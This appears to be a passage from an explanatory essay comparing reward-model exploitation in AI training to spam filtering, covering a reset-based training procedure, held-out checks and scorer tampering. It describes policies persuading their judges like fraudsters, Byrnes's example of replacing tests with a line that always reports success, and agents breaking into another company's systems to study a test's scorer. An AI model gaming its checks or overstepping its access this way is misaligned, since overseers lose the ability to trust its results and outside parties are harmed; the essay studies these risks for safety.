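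Labels are more trustworthy for spam than for a model's answers, because spam is largely defined by what the recipient wants, which the recipient knows. People judging answers can wrongly believe that a proof is valid or that medical advice is safe, and training favours answers that make such mistakes more likely. Fraud is the exception in email, since a victim may label the criminal's message as legitimate, and a policy that learns to persuade its judges has more in common with a fraudster than with someone selling pills.

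The harm from a miss varies more for AI than for spam. Gleave discusses a hypothetical self-driving car that gets 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 10 for crashing, and mistakenly gets 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. Someone could exploit this error, but doing so would only annoy the passenger. A reward model can contain many such errors and still be useful.

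A classifier that stops 99.9% of attempts would be excellent for bulk spam, where one message in a thousand getting through does little harm. It may not be enough when a single success could cause severe or irreversible harm, because an attacker can keep trying.

Control over the adversary is the clearest difference in the developer's favour. No provider can make a spammer forget what he has learned. Gleave proposed a procedure that depends on exactly this power:

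1. Save a copy of the policy and train it against the current reward model.
2. Have people judge the answers it now gives.
3. Retrain the reward model on their judgements.
4. Return to the saved copy of the policy and train it again with the new reward model.
5. Repeat until people approve of the result, and only then save a new copy.

A policy can still exploit the reward model on each attempt, but the developer then discards that policy and returns to a saved one that has never been rewarded for the exploit. This would also reduce Gleave's worry about side effects. The developer can also compare policies trained with the old and new reward models, since a large difference may reveal an exploit. Gleave expected the procedure to need many more comparisons than ordinary training. Wolf and colleagues later got their most reliable results by starting again from the original policy, which suggests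 that resetting is worth some of the extra comparisons.

The developer can also limit the policy, with a KL penalty or by restricting its tools, and can look inside it for signs of an exploit. Beigi and colleagues' auditor, for instance, used the reward model's internal activity. Mail providers had no such access to spammers. But the developer has these advantages only during training. Once the model is public, people who write jailbreaks are as free as spammers, and the developer can't reset them.

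The comparison also depends on whether the adversary can change the scorer itself. A spammer can poison a filter's training mail but normally can't change its code. A policy that only writes answers is in a similar position, but an agent that can run programs may be able to alter its scorer. In an example from Byrnes, a policy rewarded for code that passes a set of tests could get full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

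During a security test, some agents broke into another company's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In this case at least, the agents behaved more like a spammer studying a filter than like Turner's student.

Developers can respond by keeping the scorer out of the agent's reach and by reserving some checks that they don't use in training. A policy gets no reward for fooling a reserved check, so training doesn't directly favor policies that can fool it. But companies don't like to abandon an expensive model because it failed one check. If they adjust the training and try again until a version passes, the check influences which version they keep. Suppose a check wrongly passes 10% of unsafe models and a company tries ten versions,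 all unsafe. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 65%.
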